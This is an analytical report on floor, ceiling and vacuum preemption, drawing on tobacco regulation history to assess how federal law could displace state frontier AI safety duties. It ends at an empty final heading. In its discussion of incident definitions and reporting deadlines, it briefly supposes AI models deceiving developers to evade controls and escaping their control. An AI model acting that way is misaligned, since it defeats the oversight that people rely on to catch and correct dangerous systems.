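# Floor and Ceiling Preemption: The Public Health Record and What Each Design Would Mean for Frontier AI Safety

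## What preemption is and which AI safety duties are at stake

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law. In the United States, a federal law can preempt a state law, and a state law can preempt a city or county ordinance. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, lists drugs and medical devices, banking, air transportation, securities, automobile safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive federal statutes shape. Fu and Phillips-Robins noted in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025) that Congress has repeatedly had to decide whether to preempt state law on new technologies over the past century. Congress now faces that decision for the most capable artificial intelligence models.

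Federal law can displace state law because the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, judges in every state must apply the federal one.

### How a federal law displaces a state law

Preemption is express when a federal statute itself says that it displaces state law. *The Law of Preemption* (Schweitzer, 2011), a handbook for state government lawyers, gives the example of a 1994 federal statute that forbids states to enforce any law "related to a price, route, or service of any motor carrier". A state cap on trucking rates would conflict with that clause.

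Conflict preemption needs no such clause. Federal law requires employers to pay most workers time and a half for overtime. If a state ordered employers to pay only the regular hourly wage for those hours, no employer could obey both laws, and federal law would override the state law. Courts sometimes also find a conflict when a company could obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. That test is looser and its results are harder to predict.

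Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that states have no room to act. Nuclear safety is the usual example. In such a field, even state rules that agree with the federal ones are preempted. The Congressional Research Service primer describes a 1947 case in which the Supreme Court rejected state claims against a grain warehouse on this ground, although federal standards might be less strict than the state's. A federal statute can therefore override stricter state law without mentioning it.

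### Floors, ceilings and vacuums

Those categories describe how a court concludes that federal law has displaced state law, but most of the policy argument is about what states may still do afterwards.

Under floor preemption, a higher government sets a minimum, and lower governments may require more but not less. *Fundamentals of Preemption* (2019), a fact sheet from the public health law organization ChangeLab Solutions, describes this as the most common form and gives the federal minimum wage as an example. The federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, and states and localities may set a higher one. The civil rights laws of the 1960s and the environmental laws of the 1970s mostly follow the same pattern. The Clean Water Act, for instance, allows states to adopt stricter water standards than the federal ones, but not laxer ones.

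Under ceiling preemption, a higher government sets a rule that lower governments may not exceed. People who say "preemption" without an adjective usually mean this. The federal pesticide statute, for example, bars states from imposing labeling requirements different from its own. A state could not require the word "poison" in red letters on every pesticide label unless federal regulators already did.

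Mermin pointed out in *Preemption* (2009), an introduction for public health workers, that the name "ceiling" is misleading, because a preemptive ceiling usually forbids weaker state rules as well as stronger ones. It usually also forbids rules that are merely different, such as those that require different wording or another way of measuring the same thing. This matters more than the ban on weaker rules, which has little effect because companies must meet the federal standard anyway. A state that suspects the federal approach is addressing the wrong problem cannot try another one.

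Under vacuum preemption, a higher government forbids lower governments to regulate and sets no standard of its own. In 2016 Alabama barred its cities and counties from setting a minimum wage and created no state minimum, which left only the federal one. Iowa bars local governments from requiring paid sick leave and has no state requirement either, and ChangeLab Solutions mentions no federal floor in that case.

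The binding duty is the strictest rule a company must meet under federal and state law combined, and it matters both to the company and to the people its products might harm. Under a floor, the binding duty in each state is the stricter of the federal and state rules. Under a ceiling, it is the federal rule everywhere. Under a vacuum, neither government supplies a specific rule, and only general law applies, to the extent that the statute does not preempt it.

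A federal floor and a federal ceiling that set the same standard therefore have the same effect in a state that has no law of its own and never passes one. They differ only where a state has gone further than the federal standard or would later do so. A strict ceiling can also require more of companies in most states than a weak floor would, which a comparison of the designs alone would miss.

### Two levels of government

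Federal law can preempt state law, and state law can preempt local law. Both can happen on one subject, such as the minimum wage. Congress set a floor for the states, and many states then imposed a ceiling on their cities.

Much of the public health evidence concerns states preempting local governments. Hodge and Corbett (2016), in *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions*, report that most states stop local governments from setting stricter limits on pesticide use, and that most also restrict or forbid local regulation of firearms. Several states bar local rules on toys in restaurant children's meals without setting a state rule, a small-scale example of vacuum preemption.

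States generally have more power over their cities and counties than Congress has over states. States are sovereign governments, and the Constitution restrains Congress from directing them. Cities and counties have only the powers their state grants, and the state can generally take those powers back unless its constitution guarantees local self-rule. States can also punish local governments and officials. Tempe, Arizona, dropped a plan to require paid sick leave after the state legislature threatened to withhold all its state funding, and several states fine local officials or remove them from office for passing gun control laws. Congress has no comparable power over state officials, though it can attach conditions to federal money, as it did when it threatened to withhold highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21.

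Evidence about cities therefore applies only partly to states. It is most useful for understanding how industries behave and what happens to stricter rules once a higher government forbids them. It is less useful for predicting how hard a state will resist, because a state attorney general has resources that a town council does not.

### What lawmakers now ask of frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify these companies by how much computation they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. Lawmakers are most concerned about catastrophic risk, the statutory term for the gravest harms a model might cause or help someone cause. Definitions vary, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study of nine state, international and industry frameworks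 as of June 2026, puts the usual threshold in state bills at 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The routes to such harm include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out with little human control, and, in most bills, loss of human control over the model itself.

The central duty is to write and publish a safety framework, in which the developer explains which dangers it looks for, what it will do if it finds them, and how it protects its models. Developers may black out commercially sensitive parts. Without a framework, a developer could discover a dangerous ability late in development, with a release date approaching and no rule about when to stop. Publication lets outsiders check whether the developer does what it promised.

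In a risk assessment, the developer applies the framework to a particular model. The developer tests whether the model could, for example, help a user make a weapon or break into computer systems, and then adds safeguards in proportion to what it finds. The aim is to identify the danger before the public has access. Most frameworks also include a security duty, which mainly covers the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it turns an input into an output. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

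Incident reports cover failures that happen despite precautions. A developer must notify the authorities within a fixed time, commonly 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Without these reports, a government may learn of a failure too late to contain it, and other developers may repeat it.

Outside audits address a company's temptation to overlook or play down its own product's faults. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led work on part of the European Union's code of practice, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Audits are the least settled of these duties. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York removed an audit requirement from their bills before they became law, while legislators in Illinois kept one.

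Whistleblower protection forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report dangers or violations to the authorities. It is meant for cases where staff know of a hazard that no regulator or auditor has seen. According to CSIS, safety researchers widely regard it as cheap and highly effective. This is expert judgment, and the effect has not yet been measured because the oldest state frontier law dates only from September 2025.

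Penalties, usually fines, are meant for companies that ignore the other duties. The industry's record on voluntary promises gives some reason to want penalties. Leading AI companies signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and CSIS cites a tracker that later gave Anthropic a B– for keeping them and other leading developers a C or worse. Grades from an outside monitoring project are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

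A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes this duty.

Almost every duty on the list concerns process. Few limit what a model may do, in the way that a clean water standard limits what a factory may discharge. A "stricter" AI law is therefore typically one with an extra duty, a shorter deadline or an independent check, and the design of a federal statute would determine whether those additions remain in force. For example, New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days in most cases. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a floor, a developer covered by New York's law would still have to report there within 72 hours. If the 15-day deadline were a ceiling, New York's deadline would lapse and 15 days would apply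 everywhere. If Congress barred state AI laws and set no deadline of its own, developers would have no statutory deadline in either state.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

In June, the law firm DLA Piper counted three states with frontier AI laws and warned that a bipartisan federal draft could preempt all of those laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but members had introduced dozens of bills by September (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). They include a national frontier safety bill that members of both parties introduced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). The White House has asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt state AI laws it considers burdensome.

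Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, after winning them in the November midterm elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda. Democrats also won a majority of the governors' races, which Bracy, in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, interprets as a swing toward more oversight in the states too. None of this settles which design Congress would choose, because Donald Trump remains president and can veto bills, and the July bill had sponsors from both parties.

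### Duties, experiments and incentives

The choice between floor and ceiling preemption affects which safety duties would bind a frontier developer in practice and whether lawmakers could tighten them as models become more capable.

Preemption also affects what states can try. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" for the rest of the country, and this has happened in public health. The American Public Health Association's *Impact of Preemptive Laws on Public Health* (2016) traces state smoking restrictions to local ones, and the federal menu labeling law of 2010 to city rules that states had taken up. Policy researchers call this spread diffusion. How much of it would continue under a federal floor, a ceiling or a vacuum?

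Mermin observed that businesses tend to favor ceilings because a floor sets a minimum they must meet without limiting what states may add. Exceptions include companies that have already paid to adapt to varied state rules and see no reason to make things easier for competitors. An industry may want a single rule for uniformity. It may also engage in defensive preemption, seeking a federal or state rule mainly to displace stricter rules from lower levels of government. Would frontier developers gain by seeking a federal standard weaker than the state laws it replaced?

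## How the wording of a federal law makes it a floor or a ceiling

Congress rarely writes "floor" or "ceiling" into a statute. Courts have to infer which one it created from a sentence or two of text, and lawyers can argue for years over a single word. The text names a subject, usually compares state rules on that subject with the federal rule, and often includes exceptions. Other provisions determine whether injured people can still sue and which officials can take violators to court.

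### Direction and subject

Whether a preemption clause is a floor or a ceiling depends on how it compares state standards with the federal one. Mermin quotes the Clean Air Act, under which a state may not adopt an emission standard "which is less stringent than" the federal one. The state may set a stricter one, so this is a floor. If Congress replaced "less stringent than" with "different from", the same sentence would be a ceiling. Charlie Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that the federal statute on medical devices has that wording, so no state may set a device requirement "which is different from" the federal one. The federal nutrition labeling statute has the same effect with the words "not identical to".

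Even a clause of this kind lets a state copy the federal rule exactly, as it can with pesticide labels. The copy adds no new duty, but it gives the state its own law to enforce.

Some clauses bar state rules on a subject without comparing them to the federal rule. For decades the federal cigarette labeling act barred any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Under such wording, a state cannot even copy the federal rule, and the bar applies whether the federal rule is strict, weak or missing. In the airline act, Congress deliberately removed much of the federal rule, cutting back control of fares and routes so that competition would set them.

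The clause's subject matter determines how many state laws it blocks. The 1978 airline act left states free to regulate airport zoning, pilot licensing and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. Bullock contrasts it with a failed 2025 proposal in Congress to bar enforcement of state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", with a few exceptions. He writes that the 1978 equivalent would have been a bar on state laws regulating airplanes.

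The verb in a preemption clause affects its reach as much as the noun does. A clause that preempts state laws "relating to" a subject reaches any law with a connection to it. The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, preempts only a state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, so a general trespass law still applies to spammers.

When a federal law's wording is unclear, courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law. Schweitzer reports that the Supreme Court applied this presumption to an express preemption clause in 2008, by five votes to four. In 2016 the Court declined to apply it to another such clause. States can therefore now rely less on ambiguity, so the drafting matters more.

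### Savings clauses and lawsuits for damages

A savings clause lists the state laws or lawsuits that a federal statute still allows. It often concerns common law, the judge-made law under which people sue over negligence or defective products. A verdict can work much like a regulation, because a carmaker that must pay for every injury an airbag would have prevented will probably install airbags.

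In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out a suit over a car without an airbag, even though the savings clause in the federal auto safety statute provided that compliance with a federal safety standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice among several restraint devices, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have taken that choice away. The federal standard therefore acted as a ceiling, although it was called a minimum standard. Schweitzer explains that the savings clause protected the suit from the statute's express preemption clause but not from conflict preemption.

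In two later drug cases, whether patients could sue depended on whether federal law allowed the manufacturer to strengthen its label on its own. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over an inadequate warning because the brand-name manufacturer could have strengthened its label before federal regulators approved the change. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), it rejected similar claims against generic manufacturers because they could not change their labels on their own. A federal law that requires a frontier developer to publish and follow its own safety framework would rarely prevent the developer from taking extra precautions. A law under which regulators approved particular safeguards, and forbade changes without permission, could give the developer the same defense the generic manufacturers had.

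Congress can also limit liability directly. The White House has proposed barring states from penalizing AI developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", which could block some lawsuits as well as regulations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would preserve common-law remedies but make licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited.

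A savings clause may protect very little. A Senate Commerce Committee document attacking the 2025 proposal argued that the proposal's exception did not save any state or local law and was "just drafted to appear as though it does". That is an opponent's reading, and no court tested it because the proposal failed. *Geier* is better evidence, because an explicit savings clause in that case failed to protect a lawsuit.

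### Who may enforce the federal rule

A state that loses the power to write rules may still have the power to enforce federal ones. The federal children's online privacy law, for example, allows a state attorney general to "bring a civil action on behalf of the residents of the State". The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill of July 2026, would let the U.S. attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

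Without a provision like that, a ceiling depends on one federal enforcer. If the federal agency lacks staff or interest, the duty goes largely unenforced, and states cannot step in to enforce it. In Mermin's example from banking, a federal agency issued a regulation that essentially barred state regulators from investigating national banks. The Supreme Court partly overturned it in 2009, after the mortgage crisis. Mermin thinks the absence of state regulators may have made that crisis worse, which is plausible but unmeasured.

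### A simple rule for the binding duty

Let F be the strictness of the federal standard and S that of the strictest state law that applies to the company. If no state has a rule, S is zero.

| Design | Binding duty | Effect of the new federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The higher of F and S | Raises the duty if F is higher than S; otherwise no change |
| Ceiling | F | Raises the duty if F is higher than S; lowers it if F is lower |
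| Vacuum | None | Removes S |

The rule works only for duties that can be compared on one scale, such as deadlines, fines or pollution limits. Suppose federal law requires a developer to send regulators an annual report, and a state requires an outside audit. Neither duty is "higher", because they differ in kind. Under a floor, the developer must do both. Under a ceiling, the result depends on which subjects the federal law preempts. A clause covering all "safety requirements" would eliminate the audit requirement, while one covering only "reporting requirements" would probably leave it in force.

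Duties that look alike can also differ in kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft changes the definition of a "critical safety incident" found in state laws. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model that deceives its developer to get around controls has caused an incident only if it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A state with a broader definition and a later deadline would be stricter about some incidents and laxer about others, so no single value of S could describe it.

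Conflict preemption can turn a nominal floor into a ceiling, as in *Geier*, so that F binds even where S is higher. Enforcement may also fall short of F, which measures only what federal law requires.

### One reporting deadline under five designs

Suppose a federal law requires developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, and a state law sets a stricter deadline of 15 days for the same incidents. The table shows which deadline would bind a developer covered by both laws, first in this case and then with the deadlines swapped.

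| Design | Federal 30 days, state 15 days | Federal 15 days, state 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 15 days | 15 days |
| Ceiling | 30 days | 15 days |
| Ceiling limited to "catastrophic risk" | 30 days for catastrophic incidents, 15 for the rest | 15 days |
| Ceiling that saves "generally applicable" laws | 30 days, or 15 where a general state law also applies | 15 days |
| Vacuum | No statutory deadline | No statutory deadline |

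Under the floor, the developer would report to the state by day 15 and to the federal agency by day 30.

The ceiling limited to catastrophic risk would keep the state's shorter deadline only for less serious incidents and give developers twice as long to report the worst ones. If a model helped criminals steal $200 million and injured nobody, the state deadline would still apply, because the loss would be below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Developers may not know by day 15 how serious an incident is, in which case a cautious company would follow the state deadline anyway.

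Congress could avoid that odd result by limiting the federal duty and the ceiling to the same incidents and setting a federal deadline at least as short as the state's. If it limited both but kept the 30-day federal deadline, the worst incidents would still have the longer one.

A savings clause for generally applicable laws would not protect a state's 15-day reporting deadline if it appeared in a statute about AI developers. It could protect the deadline if the state required every company to report the theft of sensitive computer files within 15 days. A developer whose model weights were stolen would then have to meet that deadline. For other incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, there may be no general law of this kind.

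In the vacuum row, neither the federal nor the state deadline remains. If Congress barred all state reporting laws but kept its own 30-day rule, it would create a ceiling.

With the numbers reversed, the floor and all three ceilings give the same answer, because the state's rule is now the weaker one.

The phrases that define a federal law's scope often matter more than whether it is called a floor or a ceiling, because they determine how many state laws it affects. A ceiling on incident reports could leave state laws on chatbots, hiring software and children's safety untouched. But a federal law with a generous floor for incident reports could eliminate all of those laws if it also barred state laws "relating to artificial intelligence".

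### The dispute over "specifically regulating"

The June draft shows how much a scope phrase can leave open. It would preempt, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines "development" as what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

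No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to read it broadly. He places it between the very broad "relating to" and CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the preempted subject in their text. He thinks courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice.

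Bullock's main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California banned the sale of certain pig meat. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a sales ban. He infers that a state law would be preempted if a company could realistically obey it only by changing how it develops models, even if the law were written as a regulation of deployment.

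On this reading, the draft would reach well beyond the state frontier laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly preempt a Colorado law on automated decisions, a California law (AB 2013) on disclosing training data, and a Texas law against developing AI systems for certain purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. He is less sure that it would preempt state child-safety rules for chatbots, including one in Idaho.

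A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock overlooks the word "model". The draft defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that results from machine learning, separate from the systems people build with it. Many companies and hobbyists build AI applications, but only a few companies train frontier models. State laws often call both activities "development". The draft expressly preserves state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, which include building an application on a model that its maker has already released.

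The reply also addresses Bullock's examples. The Texas law bars the state attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system "that has not been deployed". Chatbot operators in Idaho could comply by using filters, account settings and instructions to the model, without retraining it. The Idaho law also protects model developers from liability for another company's violations. The reply concedes that the clause would probably cover the state frontier laws, parts of AB 2013 and some California privacy rules.

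The reply has the better argument on Texas and Idaho, since both laws contain text that points away from model development. The draft's findings also support the reply, because they describe the purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and a law that affects training only incidentally does not target it. Bullock's argument is stronger for a future state law that no filter or setting could satisfy, such as a limit on what a model may know about making weapons. The reply fairly calls that case "not obvious", and the answer might change as engineers learn which behaviors they can control without retraining.

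Both sides agree that the draft would preempt the state frontier laws, but its wording leaves some doubt even about that. Because many incidents occur after a model's release, a state could argue that its 15-day reporting rule applies to activities after deployment and that the savings clause therefore protects it. The deadline would then still apply to released models, but not to models still in testing. The sponsors evidently wanted to replace the state frontier laws, and a court might follow that purpose, but a clause naming incident reporting, as the FRONTIER Act's does, would settle the matter.

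The line between development and deployment is hard to draw in other cases too. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* asks how a court would classify a state law requiring bias audits of training data before a model's release. Some AI agents can adjust their own parameters while in use, which makes the line even harder to draw. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects more fundamentally that the core safety work happens during development. The group campaigns against the draft, and companies can add some safeguards after training. But the objection is still persuasive for frontier risks, because a developer has to test for a dangerous ability before release for the test to prevent harm.

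### "Undue burden" and "generally applicable"

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Just Security traces the phrase to constitutional cases that let courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The White House proposal concerns burdens on developing and using AI, and it does not require courts to weigh a state law's benefits.

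The difference could decide the outcome in the reporting example. A 15-day deadline imposes some burden, since staff must investigate quickly and may have to correct the report later. In a constitutional challenge, a state could answer that early warning might prevent a second incident. Under the White House wording, a court might consider only the burden and decide, without much guidance, whether it was "undue". Congress could solve much of this problem by writing a balancing test into the statute. Just Security was criticizing a four-page outline, and a bill might be more precise.

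The lists of state laws that Congress would leave alone include "generally applicable" laws, but it is unclear which laws qualify. Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that the most we can say is that such a law does not single out AI. California's frontier law would probably fail that test. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It prohibits the unauthorized reproduction of an artist's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it because AI had made voice cloning easy. Bullock also expects courts to disagree about older laws that happen to burden AI more than other technologies.

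Just Security adds that whether the savings clause covers a state law can depend on how a court describes that law. Some states require employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. This requirement is general if a court treats it as part of the ordinary ban on employment discrimination. But its text concerns automated tools, so a company would argue that the savings clause doesn't cover it.

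Even a law that clearly survives preemption may give little protection. Just Security accuses AI companies of telling legislators that existing law already covers AI harms, then telling judges that it does not apply to them. In pending lawsuits over chatbots linked to suicide and violence, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law does not cover it, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. Defendants often make every available argument, and courts may reject these. If courts accept them, a savings clause for generally applicable laws would preserve claims that plaintiffs could not win.

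## Tobacco: weak standards that blocked stronger ones

Congress began preempting state cigarette rules in 1965, and states began preempting local smoking rules in the 1980s. At both levels, these laws often combined a modest health rule with a bar on stricter ones.

### The labeling acts of 1965 and 1969

In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health officer, concluded that smoking was a serious enough hazard to warrant action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then issued a rule under which every cigarette pack and advertisement would have to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". New York and several other states also moved to regulate labels or advertising.

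Congress asked the FTC to wait, and in July 1965 it passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court described the Act as adopting half of the FTC's rule. The Act required a warning on packs but barred federal and state authorities from requiring one in advertisements. The pack warning, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health," was milder than the FTC's. It did not mention cancer or death, and states could not add those words.

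Congress said the Act was meant to inform the public and to protect the economy from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Official Transcript* shows that a lawyer for a smoker's family later argued that Congress had given the industry the preemption "it asked for". He was arguing against the industry, but the timing supports his claim, since the Act headed off a stronger federal rule and several state rules.

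The Act introduced a warning requirement for cigarette packs in most states, which had none. But it required less on packs than the FTC rule that was about to take effect, and it dropped that rule's requirement for warnings in advertisements.

The Act's advertising provisions were due to expire on July 1, 1969. As that date approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. California's state senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print as well as on the air.

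Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969. The Act required pack warnings to say that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette commercials from radio and television after January 1, 1971. It also let the FTC, after a delay, require warnings in print advertisements, which the agency did in 1972. These were substantial gains, but the Act also replaced the expiring bar with one that had no end date and applied only to state law. The new bar forbade any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising or promotion, so California could no longer ban print advertisements on health grounds.

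The sunset therefore forced Congress to reconsider when regulators had stronger rules ready. Federal law became stricter as a result, but the states did not regain authority. The cigarette precedent suggests that the three-year limit in the June 2026 AI draft would guarantee another debate in Congress, but not that states would regain authority.

Under the ceiling, only Congress could change the wording on packs. It next strengthened the warnings in 1984, 15 years after the second act, by requiring four rotating messages that were more explicit. In 2009 it let federal health regulators require new warnings without another act of Congress, as the preemption clause in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* now provides.

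### Warning labels as a defense in court

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942. She sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year, and her family continued the case. They argued, among other things, that the companies had failed to warn her adequately, had broken promises their advertising made about the safety of cigarettes, and had conspired to hide medical evidence.

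The companies replied that the labeling acts protected them from liability for anything they had done after 1965. A federal appeals court largely agreed, reasoning that a jury verdict requiring stronger warnings would upset the balance Congress had struck between public health and the national economy. At trial, the family could therefore rely on the companies' advertising and promotion only up to the end of 1965.

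The jury found that one company, Liggett, had failed in its duty to warn and had broken its advertising promises before 1966. But it assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to Rose Cipollone because it found that she had knowingly accepted a danger. Her estate received nothing, and her husband received $400,000 for the broken promises.

When the case reached the Supreme Court in 1992, seven justices agreed that the 1965 Act did not block lawsuits, because it barred legislatures and agencies from requiring a particular "statement", and an award of damages does not require a company to print any specific sentence. The 1969 wording was broader. Four justices, in the lead opinion, concluded that a duty enforced through damages is a "requirement", whether it comes from a statute or from judges. The bill's history supported them. The Senate had voted to preempt any state "statute or regulation",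 and House and Senate negotiators had changed this to "State law", which normally includes judge-made law.

Under the lead opinion, smokers could no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, or that upbeat advertising had cancelled out the official label. They could still sue over broken promises, intentional lies and conspiracy to deceive, because the duties behind those claims did not depend on "smoking and health". Three justices would have allowed all the claims, and two would have blocked them all.

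Cigarette makers had been fighting smokers' lawsuits since the 1950s, yet the Court noted that this appeared to be the first case in which they had used the preemption clause as a defense. They had probably wanted the 1965 Act to protect them from state warning rules and only later realized they could use it in court. *Access to Courts and Preemption of State Remedies in Collective Action Perspective* (Levy and Glicksman, 2009) finds some irony in companies relying on federal rules they had often opposed, and gives tobacco warnings as a prominent example.

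The protection had limits. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court allowed smokers to use a state law on unfair trade practices to challenge the marketing of "light" cigarettes. Congress had also shown, in a 1986 law on smokeless tobacco, that it could bar states from requiring their own health warnings while expressly preserving lawsuits for damages.

A federal AI law that bars state "requirements" on frontier developers could therefore block some negligence suits as well as state regulations, even if nobody in Congress mentioned lawsuits. A savings clause would reduce that risk but not remove it, as *Geier* showed.

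### The mixed design of the 2009 Act

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Section 916 of the amended food and drug statute divides the subject between federal and state governments. On some matters it is a ceiling, and states may not impose any requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal one. According to the FDA's *Section 916 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, these are:

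- standards for the product itself and for its manufacture
- federal review before a product goes on sale
- registration, labeling, adulteration and misbranding
- products marketed as less harmful.

On other matters it is a floor. States and localities may adopt stricter rules on the sale, distribution, possession, advertising and use of tobacco, on young people's access to it and on exposure to smoke, and they may ban sales altogether. The section does not affect tobacco taxes or product liability law.

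The 1969 bar still applied to advertising, so Congress also added an exception that lets states and localities restrict the "time, place, and manner, but not content" of cigarette advertising. A city can now regulate where a cigarette poster hangs, but it cannot require its own health warning on the poster.

Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 Act, while its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. The Act gave Philip Morris a single set of federal rules for the design, manufacture and labeling of its products. Its rivals complained that the limits on advertising and new products would also protect its market share by making it harder for smaller brands to win customers. They had a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is plausible. The Act did not cap state sales rules or taxes, or shield Philip Morris from lawsuits, so the company's support is weaker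 evidence of defensive preemption than the industry's conduct in the states is.

A statute that allows some state and local laws but preempts others can lead to disputes about which kind a given law is. When states and cities began to ban flavored tobacco, manufacturers argued that the bans were product standards, which only the FDA may set. The O'Neill Institute (2022), a health law center at Georgetown University, reported that every court to consider the argument had rejected it.

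That record contrasts with the slaughterhouse case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which California lost. A flavor ban also pressures manufacturers to change what they make, but section 916 expressly allows states to prohibit sales, which gave them a much stronger argument. The section's distinction between making and selling a product resembles the one between developing and deploying an AI model. Courts would have to guess less if Congress named the kinds of state law it wanted to keep, as it did in section 916.

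### Why the industry preferred statehouses

Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, said, "We could never win at the local level". Companies therefore tried to have tobacco rules decided by Congress or, failing that, by state legislatures, according to his account in Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017).

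Part of the reason was cost, since a company can send its best lobbyists to one state capitol but not to hundreds of council meetings. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption* (Mamudu, Osedeme and colleagues, 2020) adds that a uniform state standard prevented "bidding up", in which one town passes a strict rule and the next town passes a stricter one.

Internal documents show that the policy was deliberate. In 1994 Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states", though it did not insist on any particular wording. In January that year, Merlo (1994), also at Philip Morris, planned a campaign for statewide preemption in California. The company would sue San Francisco, create a "flurry of legislative activity" and put its own measure on the ballot. In a 1995 speech quoted in SourceWatch's *Preemptive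 legislation*, Philip Morris executive Steven Parrish described preemption as "a general strategy" for protecting the places where adults could smoke.

In public, the industry made different arguments, often through other organizations. According to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012), the main ones were that businesses in different towns needed a "level playing field", that owners should set their own smoking policies, and that local bans would hurt restaurants and bars. Internally, companies worried that smoke-free laws would make smoking less acceptable and reduce sales. Their allies often introduced a preemption bill soon after the first town in a state passed or considered a smoking ordinance.

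Opponents of the industry chose most of these quotations, and Crawford spoke after cancer had turned him against his former employers. But the Philip Morris employees were writing and speaking to colleagues, with no reason to exaggerate a plan that would embarrass the company. The documents are strong evidence that Philip Morris, the leading cigarette maker, pursued preemption mainly to stop stricter rules. They are weaker evidence about the motives of smaller companies and of the restaurant owners who repeated Philip Morris's arguments, who may have sincerely feared losing customers.

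Crosbie and Schmidt's *Preemption in Tobacco Control* (2020) identifies four methods the industry used, which were working through front groups, lobbying key policymakers, slipping preemption into other legislation, and threatening or bringing lawsuits. Health advocates responded by publicizing the issue, educating legislators, organizing nationally and recruiting lawyers. Crosbie and Schmidt offer this as a framework for anticipating preemption in other areas of public health. The framework describes tactics well, but it can't be used to predict how often they succeed because it is based on a single industry.

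### Weak state laws and their repeal

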